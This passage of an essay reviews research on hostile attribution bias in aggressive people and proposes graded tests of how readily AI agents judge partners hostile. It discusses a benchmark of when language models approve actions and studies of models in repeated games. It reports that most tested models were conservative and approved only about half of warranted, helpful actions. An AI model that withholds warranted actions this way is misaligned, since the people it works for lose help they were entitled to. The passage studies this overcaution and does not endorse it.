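Puzzo and colleagues used a newer measure, in which people rate how well a hostile word ("inconsiderate") and a benign one ("accidental") fit an ambiguous sentence. Among 67 adults, those who favoured the hostile words reported more aggression in their own lives. Some also played a game in which they could blast an opponent with unpleasant noise. When the opponent provoked them strongly, the most aggressive players were those who both favoured hostile words and paid more attention to angry faces. Hostile interpretation was therefore associated with aggression, but these sentences have no true answer either, so the association could come from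 a low criterion or from poor judgment of intent.

### Faces graded from fear or happiness to anger

Photographs give the experimenter more control. Software can blend two pictures of the same person, one angry and one frightened, in small steps. The proportion of anger in the blend serves as the evidence score, and the share of "angry" answers at each step gives a psychometric function. Most people lean towards negative readings of ambiguous faces, which McDonagh (2025) describes as a way to limit the harm from mistakes. A crossing point away from the 50% blend is therefore not unusual in itself, so studies of aggressive people need a comparison group.

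Wegrzyn, Westphal and Kissler (2017, *In your face*) tested 30 violent offenders and 15 men who had sexually abused children, all from a German prison, and 17 men from a local gym. The pictures showed 20 faces, each blended from pure fear to pure anger in steps of 10%. The men judged 40 pictures at each of the 11 steps, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each man's answers.

The violent offenders' curves reached their midpoint at a lower level of anger than the gym members' did, but only for male faces. Their midpoint did not differ significantly from the child abusers', although violent offenders called the evenly blended male faces angry more often than either other group did. Across all participants, men who reported more aggression tended to have lower thresholds, with a correlation of −.27.

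These offenders look like Agent Y. But Wegrzyn and colleagues compared only the midpoints of the curves, not their slopes, so the offenders may also have been worse at telling the expressions apart. Before the analysis, the researchers removed four violent offenders and one gym member who answered at chance or whose answers hardly changed between fear and anger. They thought these men were not cooperating, but acknowledged that the men could have had a real difficulty with faces. If so, the analysis left out the men with the lowest sensitivity. In a separate test, all three groups recognised full-strength expressions about equally well, which is some evidence that their sensitivity was similar, although such easy pictures may not reveal a small loss.

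Fear is also an awkward choice for the other end of the scale, because someone who has trouble recognising fear will call more of these blends angry even if they are no more inclined than other people to see anger.

Kuin, Masthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Perceiving the evil eye*, blended anger with happiness instead. They showed 71 violent offenders, 14 non-violent offenders and 32 prison staff 15 blends, each for 150 milliseconds. Violent offenders saw slightly more anger in the middle of the range, but the groups did not differ significantly (p = .153). Kuin and colleagues note that their groups were too small to detect a plausible difference, and that prison staff may be unusually alert to aggression.

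They estimated each man's crossing point from his total number of "happy" answers over 45 trials. This method doesn't estimate a slope, and it can hide very poor sensitivity. Someone who guesses on every trial says "happy" about half the time, so he gets the same crossing point, in the middle of the range, as a perfect, unbiased judge.

Kuin and colleagues contrast their result with clearer ones from other laboratories. Smeijers and colleagues (2017) studied forensic outpatients and found a hostile bias that extended to disgust and fear and was characteristic of pathological aggression regardless of intelligence or psychiatric diagnosis. Either a low criterion or poor discrimination between expressions could produce such a general bias, which does not look like a special skill at recognizing anger. Schönenberg and Jusyte (2014) found that violent offenders were biased only when a blend of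 expressions contained anger. Kuin and colleagues also cite a review of 15 studies, which found some kind of anger bias in most of them but little consistency.

*Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (Stein, Gehrer and colleagues, 2024) adds to the inconsistency with larger experiments comparing 65 imprisoned violent offenders with 60 other men of similar age and cognitive ability. When a face was half angry and half happy, the offenders called it angry more often than the other men did, by a little under half a standard deviation. They did not do so when the face was half angry and half afraid, the kind of blend for which Wegrzyn and colleagues had found a difference.

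The groups did not differ on blends with a 70% or 90% share of one emotion. That is compatible with a small shift in the crossing point, because shifting a steep curve changes answers mainly near its middle. In another experiment, neutral faces gradually became emotional, and participants pressed a key as soon as they recognised any emotion. Offenders needed about as much anger in the face as the other men did. Stein and colleagues conclude that the bias arises when people label an expression, after they have perceived it.

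Comparing the two tasks is useful because a value of c from one task could not locate the bias in this way. The comparison isn't decisive, because the alternative to anger was a happy face in one task and a neutral face in the other. Stein and colleagues found no significant relation between the offenders' psychopathy ratings and either result. Self-reported aggression had a correlation of .24 with "angry" answers across the whole sample, but the correlation was weaker and not significant among the offenders alone.

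### The case for better perception

A person who is unusually good at seeing anger will also notice it at lower levels, so a shifted curve does not prove that they are making mistakes. Wilkowski and Robinson (2012) found that aggressive people were particularly accurate at identifying subtle signs of facial anger, and inferred that they had greater perceptual sensitivity. Teige-Mocigemba, Hölzenbein and Klauer (2016), in *Seeing more than others*, tested how well this result generalized, using four experimental methods with different stimuli. More aggressive participants were again more accurate at identifying subtle aggressive information, but their accuracy with other emotional information was unrelated to their aggressiveness.

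The result for other emotions matters because accuracy on angry faces alone is only a hit rate, which a low criterion raises, as it does for Agent Y. If participants could have answered "angry" to the non-aggressive items, a low criterion should have made aggressive people less accurate on those items, but they were not less accurate. *Facial Affect Recognition and Psychopathy* (2022) raises the same objection to hit rates in research on psychopathy and uses d' and c instead.

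However, Taylor and Jose found false alarms in a sample of healthy people. The more physically aggressive participants were more likely to mistake non-angry expressions for angry ones. Better recognition of real anger would not cause such errors.

### A head start or a faster drift

The most detailed argument for better perception also uses response times. Brennan and Baskin-Sommers (2020), in *Aggressive Realism*, analysed the decisions of 90 incarcerated men with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence. The tally starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and moves towards one or the other as evidence comes in. When it reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer.

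In this model, a person can come to favour "angry" in two ways. The tally may already be closer to the "angry" boundary before the face appears, or the evidence from the face may push the tally more strongly towards "angry". The average rate at which the tally moves is called the *drift rate*. In *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency*, Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) interpret it as how efficiently people accumulate evidence, rather than how quickly. The distance between the boundaries is a separate quantity. A person with widely spaced boundaries collects more evidence before answering, and so is slower but more accurate.

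An invented example shows why response times help. Suppose the boundaries are 2 units apart and the tally starts halfway between them. An angry face moves the tally towards "angry" by 1 unit per second on average, a happy face moves it towards "happy" at the same rate, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit over one second. The top row gives the model's results for this case, and each of the other rows gives the results after a single change.

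| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average time to call a happy face "angry" | Average time to call a happy face "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | .88 | .12 | 0.76 s | 0.76 s |
| Head start: the tally starts 0.3 units closer to "angry" | .94 | .23 | 0.57 s | 0.92 s |
| Drift bias: every face adds 0.4 units per second towards "angry" | .94 | .23 | 0.90 s | 0.90 s |
| Better processing of anger: only angry faces add 0.4 units per second | .94 | .12 | 0.76 s | 0.76 s |

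Better processing of anger raises the hit rate without adding false alarms. The head start and the drift bias produce the same hit and false-alarm rates as each other, so counting answers can't distinguish them, but response times can. A head start makes "angry" answers quick and "happy" answers slow, while with a drift bias both answers to a given face take equally long on average.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Physically Aggressive People Spot Anger in Ambiguity* describes an experiment in which men labelled faces as quickly as they could. The faces blended anger, fear and happiness in proportions from 30% to 70%, and seemed to move towards or away from the men, who called approaching faces angry more often. More physically aggressive men answered "angry" more often whenever the blend contained anger. In the model, they had a higher drift rate for anger, but aggression was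 unrelated to the starting point or to the distance between the boundaries. Brennan and Baskin-Sommers call this aggressive realism, and suggest that these men had learned from many hostile encounters to recognise anger efficiently.

In this analysis, though, "bias" refers only to a starting point closer to "angry". Like better processing of anger, a drift bias would leave the starting point unchanged and speed up the drift towards "angry", but it would also cause false alarms. The best way to tell the two apart is to look at faces that are mostly happy or mostly afraid. For these faces, a drift bias should make the tally move towards the right answer more slowly in aggressive men than in others. Aggressive men identified anger faster without losing accuracy, which counts in favour of realism, but accuracy means little for blends near 50% because they have no correct label.

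Related work by the same researchers is partly consistent with realism. The conference poster *Physically Aggressive Individuals Show More Effective Post-Decisional Evidence Accumulation for Angry Faces* (Brennan and Baskin-Sommers, 2020) reported that when aggressive people called an angry face happy, their confidence in the answer then fell unusually steeply. Such a fall would be expected if they kept processing the evidence and noticed their mistake. A drift bias would also lower their confidence in "happy" answers, but it would do so even when those answers were right. An earlier poster, *Cognitive Mechanisms Driving Aggressive Individuals' Aberrant Emotion Recognition* (2019), reported that aggression was associated with a better ability to extract information about anger in non-threatening conditions, but also with greater impulsivity, particularly under threat.

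### Does a violent environment sharpen perception?

If hostile encounters teach people to recognise anger, those who have lived with more violence should be better at it. Frankenhuis and Bijlstra (2018) tested this in *Does exposure to hostile environments predict enhanced emotion detection?*, a preregistered study of 100 students and 100 local community members with more exposure to hostile environments. Participants tried to detect emotional faces in a crowd.

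The community group was less accurate than the students at detecting both angry and sad faces, and it had a lower threshold for reporting either emotion. People who had experienced more violence were no better at detecting anger. The results contradicted the researchers' hypothesis of better detection.

This group therefore seems to combine Agent X's low sensitivity with Agent Y's readiness to say yes. The two may be connected, since a judge with lower sensitivity should move its criterion further from the midpoint when one kind of error is worse than the other. The lower threshold also applied to sadness, so it looks like a readiness to report emotion in general rather than hostility. The study measured exposure to violence, not aggressiveness, and students may differ from other people in many ways that affect a laboratory task.

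Later results are mixed. *Exposure to Violence Is Not Associated With Accuracy in Forecasting Conflict Outcomes* (Frankenhuis, Weijman and colleagues, 2022) again found no advantage, this time in predicting how conflicts would end. But a poster, *Childhood Exposure to Unpredictable Environments Is Associated with Altered Threat-Related Perceptual Decision-Making* (Duda, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024), found that adults who reported an unpredictable childhood were better at telling threatening faces from neutral ones after a cue that signalled fear.

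A violent environment might instead affect how much hostility people expect. In *Aggressive and psychopathic traits*, Buades-Rotger, Smeijers and colleagues (2023) studied such expectations using a shooting game with 256 mostly young adults. On each trial, participants saw one of two men with his hands behind his back and had to decide whether to shoot before he drew either a gun or a phone. At any given time, one man had an 80% chance of drawing a gun and the other a 20% chance, and the two swapped probabilities several times during the game. Participants got shot if they either fired at a man with a phone or failed to fire at a man with a gun.

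The researchers used a learning model to estimate what each participant believed about the men. People with more aggressive and psychopathic traits formed hostile beliefs that were stronger, less accurate and more stable over time. Because the experimenters had set the true probabilities, they could check these beliefs for accuracy, which the questionnaire stories don't allow. The result also suggests that some people could have a low criterion because they overestimate the base rate of hostility and are slow to revise that estimate.

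### Threat in the laboratory

Comparing groups cannot show what made them different. Some experimenters have therefore made people feel threatened and observed how their judgments changed.

Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, told one group that they would later have to give a speech before a panel of judges. A control group expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Both groups then watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a factory that made mostly televisions or mostly telephones. The main product made up 60% of the items in each factory. Participants gained points if they were in one factory and lost points if they were in the other, whatever they answered. Correct judgments earned a separate reward.

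Threatened participants concluded on weaker evidence that they were in the factory that lost them points. In the fitted curves, when the television factory was the bad one, the crossing point was about 52% televisions in the control group and just under 50% in the threatened group, with similar slopes. In the diffusion model, the change was in the drift rate, with no reliable difference in the starting point, so the threat seems to have changed how much weight people gave bad news, not what they assumed before they saw any.

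Threat removed an optimistic bias, however, without creating a pessimistic one. The control group correctly identified 80% of the good factories but only 72% of the bad ones, while the threatened group correctly identified 76% of the good and 77% of the bad. The task did not involve anyone's intentions, so applying the result to hostility requires assuming that threat affects judgments of intentions in the same way.

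In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, Silva, Garrido and Soares (2024) asked 71 participants directly whether interactions between two people were aggressive. Participants watched clips of moving dots that traced the two people's bodies. Some clips showed interactions such as an altercation or a person denying accusations, and others showed one person asking the other to come closer or pick something up. In some blocks of trials, participants knew they might get an electric shock, and they reported much more anxiety in those blocks (38 out of 100, against 14).

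Threat changed neither d' nor c, although the researchers had predicted that it would raise d' and lower c. The data were about five times as probable if threat had no effect on d' as if it had one, and about seven times as probable for c. An exploratory diffusion analysis suggested that evidence for the correct answer accumulated faster under threat. Silva and colleagues are cautious about this result because decisions took about 2.5 seconds, longer than the model usually assumes, and participants began each trial looking elsewhere.

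An onlooker's face at the edge of the screen reacted to each interaction with either a fearful or a neutral expression, and this did affect the criterion. Participants adopted a lower criterion when the onlooker looked afraid, which made them readier to report aggression. The design paired each action with both expressions equally often, so the onlooker's fear carried no information about what was happening.

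*Acute stress enhances the sensitivity for facial emotions* found that stressed participants detected emotions better and faster in both happy and angry faces. Induced threat has therefore had three different effects: it reduced the evidence people needed to accept bad news, improved their detection of emotion, and left their judgments of aggression unchanged. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this variation. Participants lost points because of the bad factory, whereas the aggression in the dot displays was between strangers. Silva and colleagues suggest that threat may sharpen perception mainly when the danger concerns the viewer.

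### Retraining the crossing point

If a low threshold for seeing anger contributes to aggression, raising that threshold should reduce aggression. Penton-Voak and colleagues (2013) trained people to see happiness in ambiguous faces, using the happy-to-angry task that Kuin and colleagues later borrowed, and reported that anger and aggressive behaviour fell. Wegrzyn and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such training can work, along with a 2014 programme by Schönenberg and colleagues that addressed violent offenders' insensitivity to facial emotion. In signal detection terms, the first programme targeted the crossing point and the second targeted d'.

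At least in early studies, behaviour also changed after training. Kuin and colleagues call the results promising and cite three such studies, one of them in young people with a severe mood disorder. Two of their paper's four authors had also worked on the 2013 training study. Stein and colleagues, who had no part in that study, speak only of first evidence.

The training's success would not prove that a low criterion was the original problem, because raising the criterion would also reduce Agent X's false alarms. To find out what the training changed, researchers would need each person's full curve before and after it, including answers to plainly angry faces.

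### What a test of AI agents can borrow

The evidence suggests that aggressive people, on average, are somewhat more likely than others to call a face angry when it is an even mix of anger and another emotion, though not in every sample or with every blend. The experiments have not established whether this comes from a lower criterion for calling a face angry or from better processing of anger, and the answer may differ between groups.

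Several features of these designs would suit AI agents, although a result about faces isn't evidence of how a language model reads a server log. The most obvious is graded evidence, with researchers reporting the slope as well as the crossing point and keeping flat curves in the analysis. The experiments with happy, fearful and sad faces also show why it is useful to test judgments that don't involve hostility. An agent that is too ready to say "hostile" might be just as ready to say "careless" or "urgent", and its developers would then need to look for a different fault.

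Silva and colleagues' onlooker is also easy to adapt for AI agents. An experimenter could add an alarmed message from another agent to half of the attacks and half of the accidents. Any change in the criterion would then show how far the agent treats uninformative alarm as evidence. The agent could be the target of the suspected attack in some cases and a bystander in others, since that difference may matter in people.

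Response times are harder to use with AI agents, because a language model that gives a one-word answer does not take measurably longer when the evidence is weak. But the experimenter can present the evidence one piece at a time, as in the factory game, and ask for the probability of hostility before the first piece and after each one. If the probability is too high before any evidence arrives, the agent has a head start. If it starts at the right level but rises too much after each suspicious item, or falls too little after each reassuring one, the agent has the equivalent of a drift bias.

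An experimenter who controls how the evidence arises knows the correct size of each step. In the factory game, each television should multiply the odds of a television factory by 1.5 (.6 divided by .4), and each telephone should divide them by 1.5. The same ratio applies if suspicious log entries make up 60% of the entries from hostile partners and 40% of those from harmless ones. An agent that multiplies the odds of hostility by 2 after a suspicious entry but divides them by only 1.2 after a reassuring one will grow more suspicious of a partner whose entries are evenly split, although an even split favours neither conclusion.

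## Experiments that grade the evidence

An experimenter who controls how suspicious evidence arises, as in the factory game, can build a graded test for an AI agent. The test needs cases at many strengths of evidence, a score for the evidence in each case, and a zero point on that score where the right answer changes.

FLIPACT, which Dong and colleagues released in October 2026, is the fullest test of this kind for language models. Each question describes a physical problem, such as a dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise, so "Yes" means that the model judges an action warranted. The test does not concern hostility, but it could be adapted to do so, and anyone who adapts it will meet the same difficulties.

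### A score computed by rule

Every FLIPACT question places something on a physical scale where 0 is normal. The words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously" stand for one, two and three steps away from normal, so a very dry room is at −2 and a dangerously wet one at +3. Each tool moves the state up or down by one to three steps. If v is the state and m is the tool's effect, the evidence score is

score = |v| − |v + m|

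The score is the number of steps by which the tool brings the state closer to normal, and the right answer is "Yes" whenever the score is above 0. A humidifier that adds two steps takes a very dry room from −2 to 0, so it scores +2. An ice bath that cools by two steps takes a slightly hot person from +1 to −1, which is no closer to normal, so it scores 0 and the right answer is "No".

Language models supplied each tool's properties, but the rule computed every answer. A model that had no part in building the test re-annotated 150 tools. Its labels matched the record on the kind of effect for 92% of the tools, but on the exact size for only 67%. Dong and colleagues then altered the sizes at random at about the rate of disagreement and refitted the results. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so the comparisons between models don't depend on every label being right. But no people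 have taken the test, so it can't show whether a model is more cautious than a person.

### The same knowledge, opposite answers

A model could fail such a question because it lacks information about what a dehumidifier does. To separate missing knowledge from poor judgment, Dong and colleagues arranged questions in sets of four, combining two tools with two situations.

| | Very dry room | Dangerously wet room |
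|---|---|---|
| Humidifier (adds 2) | +2, Yes | −2, No |
| Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) | −3, No | +3, Yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of the two tools, and the situation determines which tool helps. A model that always approves of humidifiers gets two of the four right, as does one that approves of any tool when a room is dangerously wet. Of the 1,880 questions in the main set, 840 belong to a complete set of four. A simple classifier given only the wording did no better than chance on tools it had not seen.

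The same design would work for judgments of hostility. Suppose a partner agent either deletes the old copy of a database or leaves it in place. In one story, the team has agreed to delete the copy because it contains leaked passwords. In the other, the team has agreed to keep it because the new copy is faulty. Deleting the copy is suspicious only in the second story, and leaving it is suspicious only in the first. An agent that reacts to the word "deleted" will treat both deletions alike. An agent with a low criterion may accuse the partner in all four cases, but if it also gives probabilities, they should still be higher in the two suspicious cases.

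### Slopes and crossing points

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models from fifteen families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets, a common measure of a model's size). They fitted each model's answers with the curve introduced earlier:

P(yes) = σ(a(s − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity. Each extra point of evidence multiplies the odds of a "Yes" by e^a. The slope was 0.34 for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.58 for the one with 32 billion, so each point multiplied the odds by 1.4 and 1.8, respectively. Slopes rose with model size within most families. Models with steeper slopes also had a higher d' on three of four other tests of when to act, with correlations of about .7. On the fourth test, deciding whether a task needs a tool at all, slope and d' were unrelated.

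The crossing point τ represents the criterion. A positive τ means that a model needs more evidence than the rule requires before it answers "Yes" half the time. A nearly flat curve has no meaningful crossing point, and some curves cross one half far outside the range of the scores. Among the models that answered without written reasoning, 21 had a well-determined crossing point, and 18 of these were positive, so most were conservative about acting. We can't infer from this how readily they would answer "hostile", because an agent that is slow to recommend a humidifier could still be quick to accuse a partner.

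Models of the same size can have very different criteria. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. According to their published scores, the earlier release approved about 44% of the warranted actions and 22% of the unwarranted ones, while the later release approved about 76% and 48%. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 61% and 64%. A developer who replaced the earlier release with the later one would get an agent that approves actions much more often but is only slightly better at judging which are warranted.

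Among the models that Dong and colleagues could compare with and without written reasoning, reasoning raised the slope in those with 4 billion parameters or fewer but in none of the larger ones. In several larger models, it moved the crossing point towards acting, for example from +2.67 to +1.57 in Qwen3.5-27B. An agent's criterion may therefore depend on whether it reasons before it answers, so a test should use the mode in which the agent will work.

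### A threshold on evidence or a liking for "No"

A model that tends to answer "No" regardless of the question will also look conservative. Dong and colleagues checked for this in 16 models by reversing the question. They asked whether using the tool was unwise, a mistake, or something the person should avoid, rather than whether it was wise, so "No" now counted as approval of the action.

If a model requires strong evidence before it approves of an action, it should do so under both wordings. If it prefers "No", it should look reluctant under the first wording and eager under the second. Dong and colleagues therefore split the crossing point into a threshold on the evidence, τ_d, and a preference for "No", b:

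τ (usual wording) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed wording) = τ_d − b

Averaging the two crossing points gives the threshold, and half their difference gives the preference.

| | Usual wording | Reversed wordings | Threshold τ_d | Preference b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.1 | −3.4 | −0.2 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.6 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| phi-4 | +1.5 | +2.9 | +2.2 | −0.7 |

(Crossing points beyond 3 in either direction lie outside the range of the scores, so only their sign is reliable.)

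Qwen3.5-27B looks like the most conservative of these models under the usual wording because it mostly answers "No" whatever the question. After correcting for that tendency, its threshold is close to zero. Phi-4 answers "Yes" slightly more readily than "No", so the usual wording makes it look less conservative than it is. Four of the 16 models resembled Qwen3.5-27B, and the other twelve stayed conservative after the correction.

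An auditor should ask both "Was this an attack?" and "Was this an accident?", because an agent that prefers "No" would look trusting on the first question and suspicious on the second. Unlike swapping the letters that stand for the answers, this check also detects a preference for agreeing or disagreeing. Neither check identifies the cause of the remaining threshold.

Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of text and so cannot be biased toward a particular answer word. Its crossing point was +1.35, which shows that a conservative criterion can arise without a bias toward the word "No".

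### The sign of the evidence, but hardly its size

The biggest problem with FLIPACT's slopes is that the models' answers did not follow the S-shaped curve. For the 21 models with well-determined crossing points, the median share of "Yes" answers at each score was as follows.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

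The rate of "Yes" answers jumps once, between −1 and 0, and changes little on either side. No model's rate was reliably higher at +3 than at +1. The jump comes one step too early, since the right answer at 0 is still "No". All the cases at 0 are slight overshoots, like the ice bath, and models answered "Yes" to these almost as often as to helpful actions. They were better at recognising other useless actions, such as using an electrical tool where there was no electricity.

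FLIPACT's score partly explains the flat stretches, because it measures how much good an action would do rather than how strongly the evidence favours "Yes". In the main set, every tool with a positive score restores the state exactly to normal. The score is higher when the original problem was worse, but the right answer is just as clear at +1 as at +3. A perfect judge would therefore also produce a step, from 0% to 100%. Unlike a perfect judge, the median model approved of only about half of the helpful actions, however large the benefit.

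Whatever the reason for the step, it changes what the slope means. A model might say "Yes" to 15% of harmful actions and 47% of helpful ones, the median rates in the main set, regardless of the size of the harm or help. A curve through these two rates, placed at the average harmful and helpful scores (about −1.7 and +1.5), has a slope of 0.5 and a crossing point of about 1.8. The curve predicts that the share of "Yes" will rise from 41% at +1 to 65% at +3, but in this model it stays at 47%. The slope measures only the gap between the two rates, so a model can have a sizeable slope even if it cannot tell stronger evidence from weaker.

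The crossing point suffers more. In 9 of the 21 models the share of "Yes" answers never reached one half at any score, so the crossing point belongs to the fitted curve and to nothing the model did. Dong and colleagues accordingly read τ only by its sign and rank. They also found that τ closely follows c divided by d':

τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d'

A model with a c of 0.5 would have a τ of about 1.5 if its d' were 1, but only 0.7 if its d' were 2. Better discrimination can therefore bring τ closer to zero even when c stays the same, and this explains part of the drift towards zero in larger models. Comparisons of an agent before and after training should report c and d' as well as τ.

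In a test of hostility, an agent that responds only to the sign of the evidence would treat one odd log entry the same as ten if both pointed towards an attack. Developers would miss this if they looked only at a slope. They should plot the share of "hostile" answers at each evidence score and check on new cases whether a curve predicts the answers better than a single step. In FLIPACT, the curve did not reliably predict better than the step for 18 of the 21 models.

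### A criterion tied to its test

FLIPACT gives little support for the idea that a developer can measure an agent's criterion once and rely on it elsewhere. Across 18 models, the crossing point correlated with c on four other tests of when to act at −.01, −.02, +.19 and +.51. The last correlation fell to +.21 without three of the models. The 18 models' criteria did not differ much from one another, which makes any relation hard to detect, but a strong general trait should have produced clearer correlations.

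(When Dong and colleagues moved a model's criterion by training, its criterion on the other tests did move in the same direction. A shift can therefore carry over even though the starting position doesn't.)

The set of available answers is one likely reason. On a test of whether to call a software tool, JEV had a c of −1.15, a strong readiness to act, when it judged a single statement. When it could also choose to ask the user for missing details, c rose to +0.02. An agent that must choose between "attack" and "accident" might likewise accuse partners it would question if it could. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to language models' judgments of texts, describes the criterion as a property of the model together with its prompt. An auditor who wants to know how readily an agent will accuse its partners should therefore test it with the same instructions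 and response options it will have in use.

### An example with defections

In a repeated game, a hostility score can measure the evidence directly. The following example illustrates this, but nobody has run it as a study.

An agent watches a partner play ten rounds. A harmless partner always means to cooperate, but 10% of its moves come out as defections by error. A hostile partner defects in 40% of rounds, perhaps because it wants to exploit the agent without being too obvious. Each defection is four times as likely from the hostile partner (.4 against .1), and each cooperative move is only two thirds as likely (.6 against .9). In natural logarithms, a defection adds 1.39 to the evidence for hostility and a cooperative move subtracts 0.41. After k defections in ten rounds, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

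score = 1.79k − 4.05

| Defections in ten rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence score | −4.1 | −2.3 | −0.5 | +1.3 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| Share of harmless partners | 35% | 39% | 19% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of hostile partners | 0.6% | 4% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 20% |

If hostile and harmless partners are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the best turning point is where the score is zero, at k = 2.26. The agent should therefore call a partner harmless after two or fewer defections and hostile after three or more. It will then catch 83% of hostile partners and wrongly accuse 7% of harmless ones.

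Suppose another agent's curve crosses one half at 1.5 defections, where the score is about −1.4. The evidence there favours a harmless partner by about 4 to 1, so the agent must be biased towards accusing by the same factor. It might assume that 80% of partners are hostile, or treat a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it accuses every partner that defects at least twice and no others, it will catch 95% of hostile partners but also accuse 26% of harmless ones.

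The first agent has no bias, but its c is about +0.25 because defections come in whole numbers and the two kinds of partner don't produce bell curves of equal width. The zero of the evidence score is therefore a better reference point here than the midpoint between the curves.

Because defections come in whole numbers, the experimenter also can't locate the turning point precisely. An agent that never accuses after one defection and always does after two could favour hostility by odds anywhere between 1.6:1 and nearly 10:1. The experimenter can narrow this range by changing the number of cooperative moves. Two defections score +0.3 in eight rounds, −0.5 in ten and −1.3 in twelve.

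An early turning point could also occur because the agent underestimates how often a harmless partner defects by accident. An agent that puts this rate at only 2.5% of moves will switch to "hostile" at about 1.5 defections, even if it considers both kinds of partner equally likely and both errors equally bad. Longer games distinguish this mistake from a general tendency to answer "hostile".

| Turning point, in defections | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 40 rounds |
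|---|---|---|---|
| Correct error rate, no leaning | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Correct error rate, hostility favoured 4 to 1 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Error rate taken to be 2.5%, no leaning | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The leaning lowers the turning point by the same 0.8 defections in every game, while the mistake about how often partners fail by accident lowers it by about a third. Developers could correct the mistake by giving the agent accurate figures, but this would do little to reduce the leaning.

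The scores also depend on how the experimenter assumes a hostile partner behaves. Mahadew and Shock derive a similar rule for a hostile player who intends to defect every time. If 10% of moves flip and both explanations start out equally likely, the turning point in ten rounds is five defections rather than 2.26. An agent should therefore forgive many more defections if it expects hostile partners to defect every time than if it expects them to defect less often. The prompt has to describe how both hostile and cooperative partners behave. Otherwise, the experimenter can't call any turning point wrong.

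### Computed scores and rated stories

In questionnaires like that of Combs and colleagues, human raters decide which stories count as ambiguous, using their own criteria. A group readier to see intent would place different stories at the middle of the scale, so an agent might look suspicious compared with one group and ordinary compared with another. The step from a rating of 2 to 3 also may not represent as much evidence as the step from 4 to 5, so the slope of a curve plotted against ratings is hard to interpret. In the game, each defection adds the same amount to the score, and the zero point does not depend on anyone's opinion.

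But a formula can score only the kinds of evidence its author has included, and nobody knows how much more likely a hostile colleague is than a harmless one to send a sarcastic message or a suspiciously well-timed apology. Human raters can at least judge this kind of evidence, which agents at work will encounter more often than counts of defections.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) uses stories, written with help from a language model, in which every event appears with four different motives against an identical background. The motive is therefore known, unlike in the questionnaire stories, but there is no measure of how strongly each story points to it. Five language models screened the stories. Such raters are cheap, but they may share weaknesses with the models under test. If they all tended to overlook subtle malice, the screening could remove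 the stories most useful for detecting that weakness.

Language models can also replace the human raters who score people's written answers. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) fine-tunes models for this task. That would make large studies easier, but it would not grade the evidence in the story.

An experimenter could combine the two approaches by generating a partner's record from known probabilities and then embedding it in realistic messages and logs. Raters would see only the surrounding text and check that it did not sound more sinister in some cases than in others. The computed score would still apply as long as that text added no evidence.

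### Language-model agents and unexplained harm

Several experiments have exposed language models to defections or other harmful moves. None of those described here reports both how often a model called an attack hostile and how often it called an accident hostile. Most record only whether the model retaliated.

An agent's retaliation is weak evidence that it judged its partner hostile. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It also defected in every round when the researchers told it beforehand that the partner would defect only once. Constant defection earns the most points against such a partner, so GPT-4 could have defected without thinking the partner hostile.

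When the researchers instead told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again in the third round. It may have reinterpreted the defection as an accident, or it may have taken the remark as a hint to be lenient. Repeating the test with the same remark and a hostile partner would have shown whether GPT-4 could still recognise hostility. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its severity may not be typical. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews more recent work in which language models cooperate more than people do and often use forgiving strategies.

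*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) comes closer to a graded test. The open model Mixtral 8x7B played 250 games against partners that defected at random, with a probability that varied between games. Mixtral defected more often against partners that defected more, along a roughly S-shaped curve. But against partners that never defected, it defected more than 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others, with the same prompt and little randomness in its answers. Averaging such games could produce a shallow curve even if Mixtral behaved consistently within each one, so a researcher should fit the games separately before concluding that the model is insensitive.

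Newer models have also faced harmful moves, but no accidental ones for comparison. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) made a partner defect in one round. The agent retaliated, then cooperated again after the partner made a conciliatory move in the next round. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) showed four commercial models the outcome of a previous round and let them apologise before choosing their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, but continued to defect even when the opponent cooperated. Because a model's words and moves can differ, a test of whether models see hostility should ask them to judge intent separately from choosing a response. Ufeoshi and colleagues' design would need only a stated error rate and some outcomes that really were errors to become such a test.

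Another design lets the experimenter examine an agent's rule for forgiveness before it plays. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote strategies in plain language, and the researchers converted these into computer programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. An experimenter could give such a program all 1,024 possible ten-round records of a partner's moves and see which ones lead it to retaliate. But the result would describe the written strategy, and the model that wrote it might behave differently if it played the game itself.

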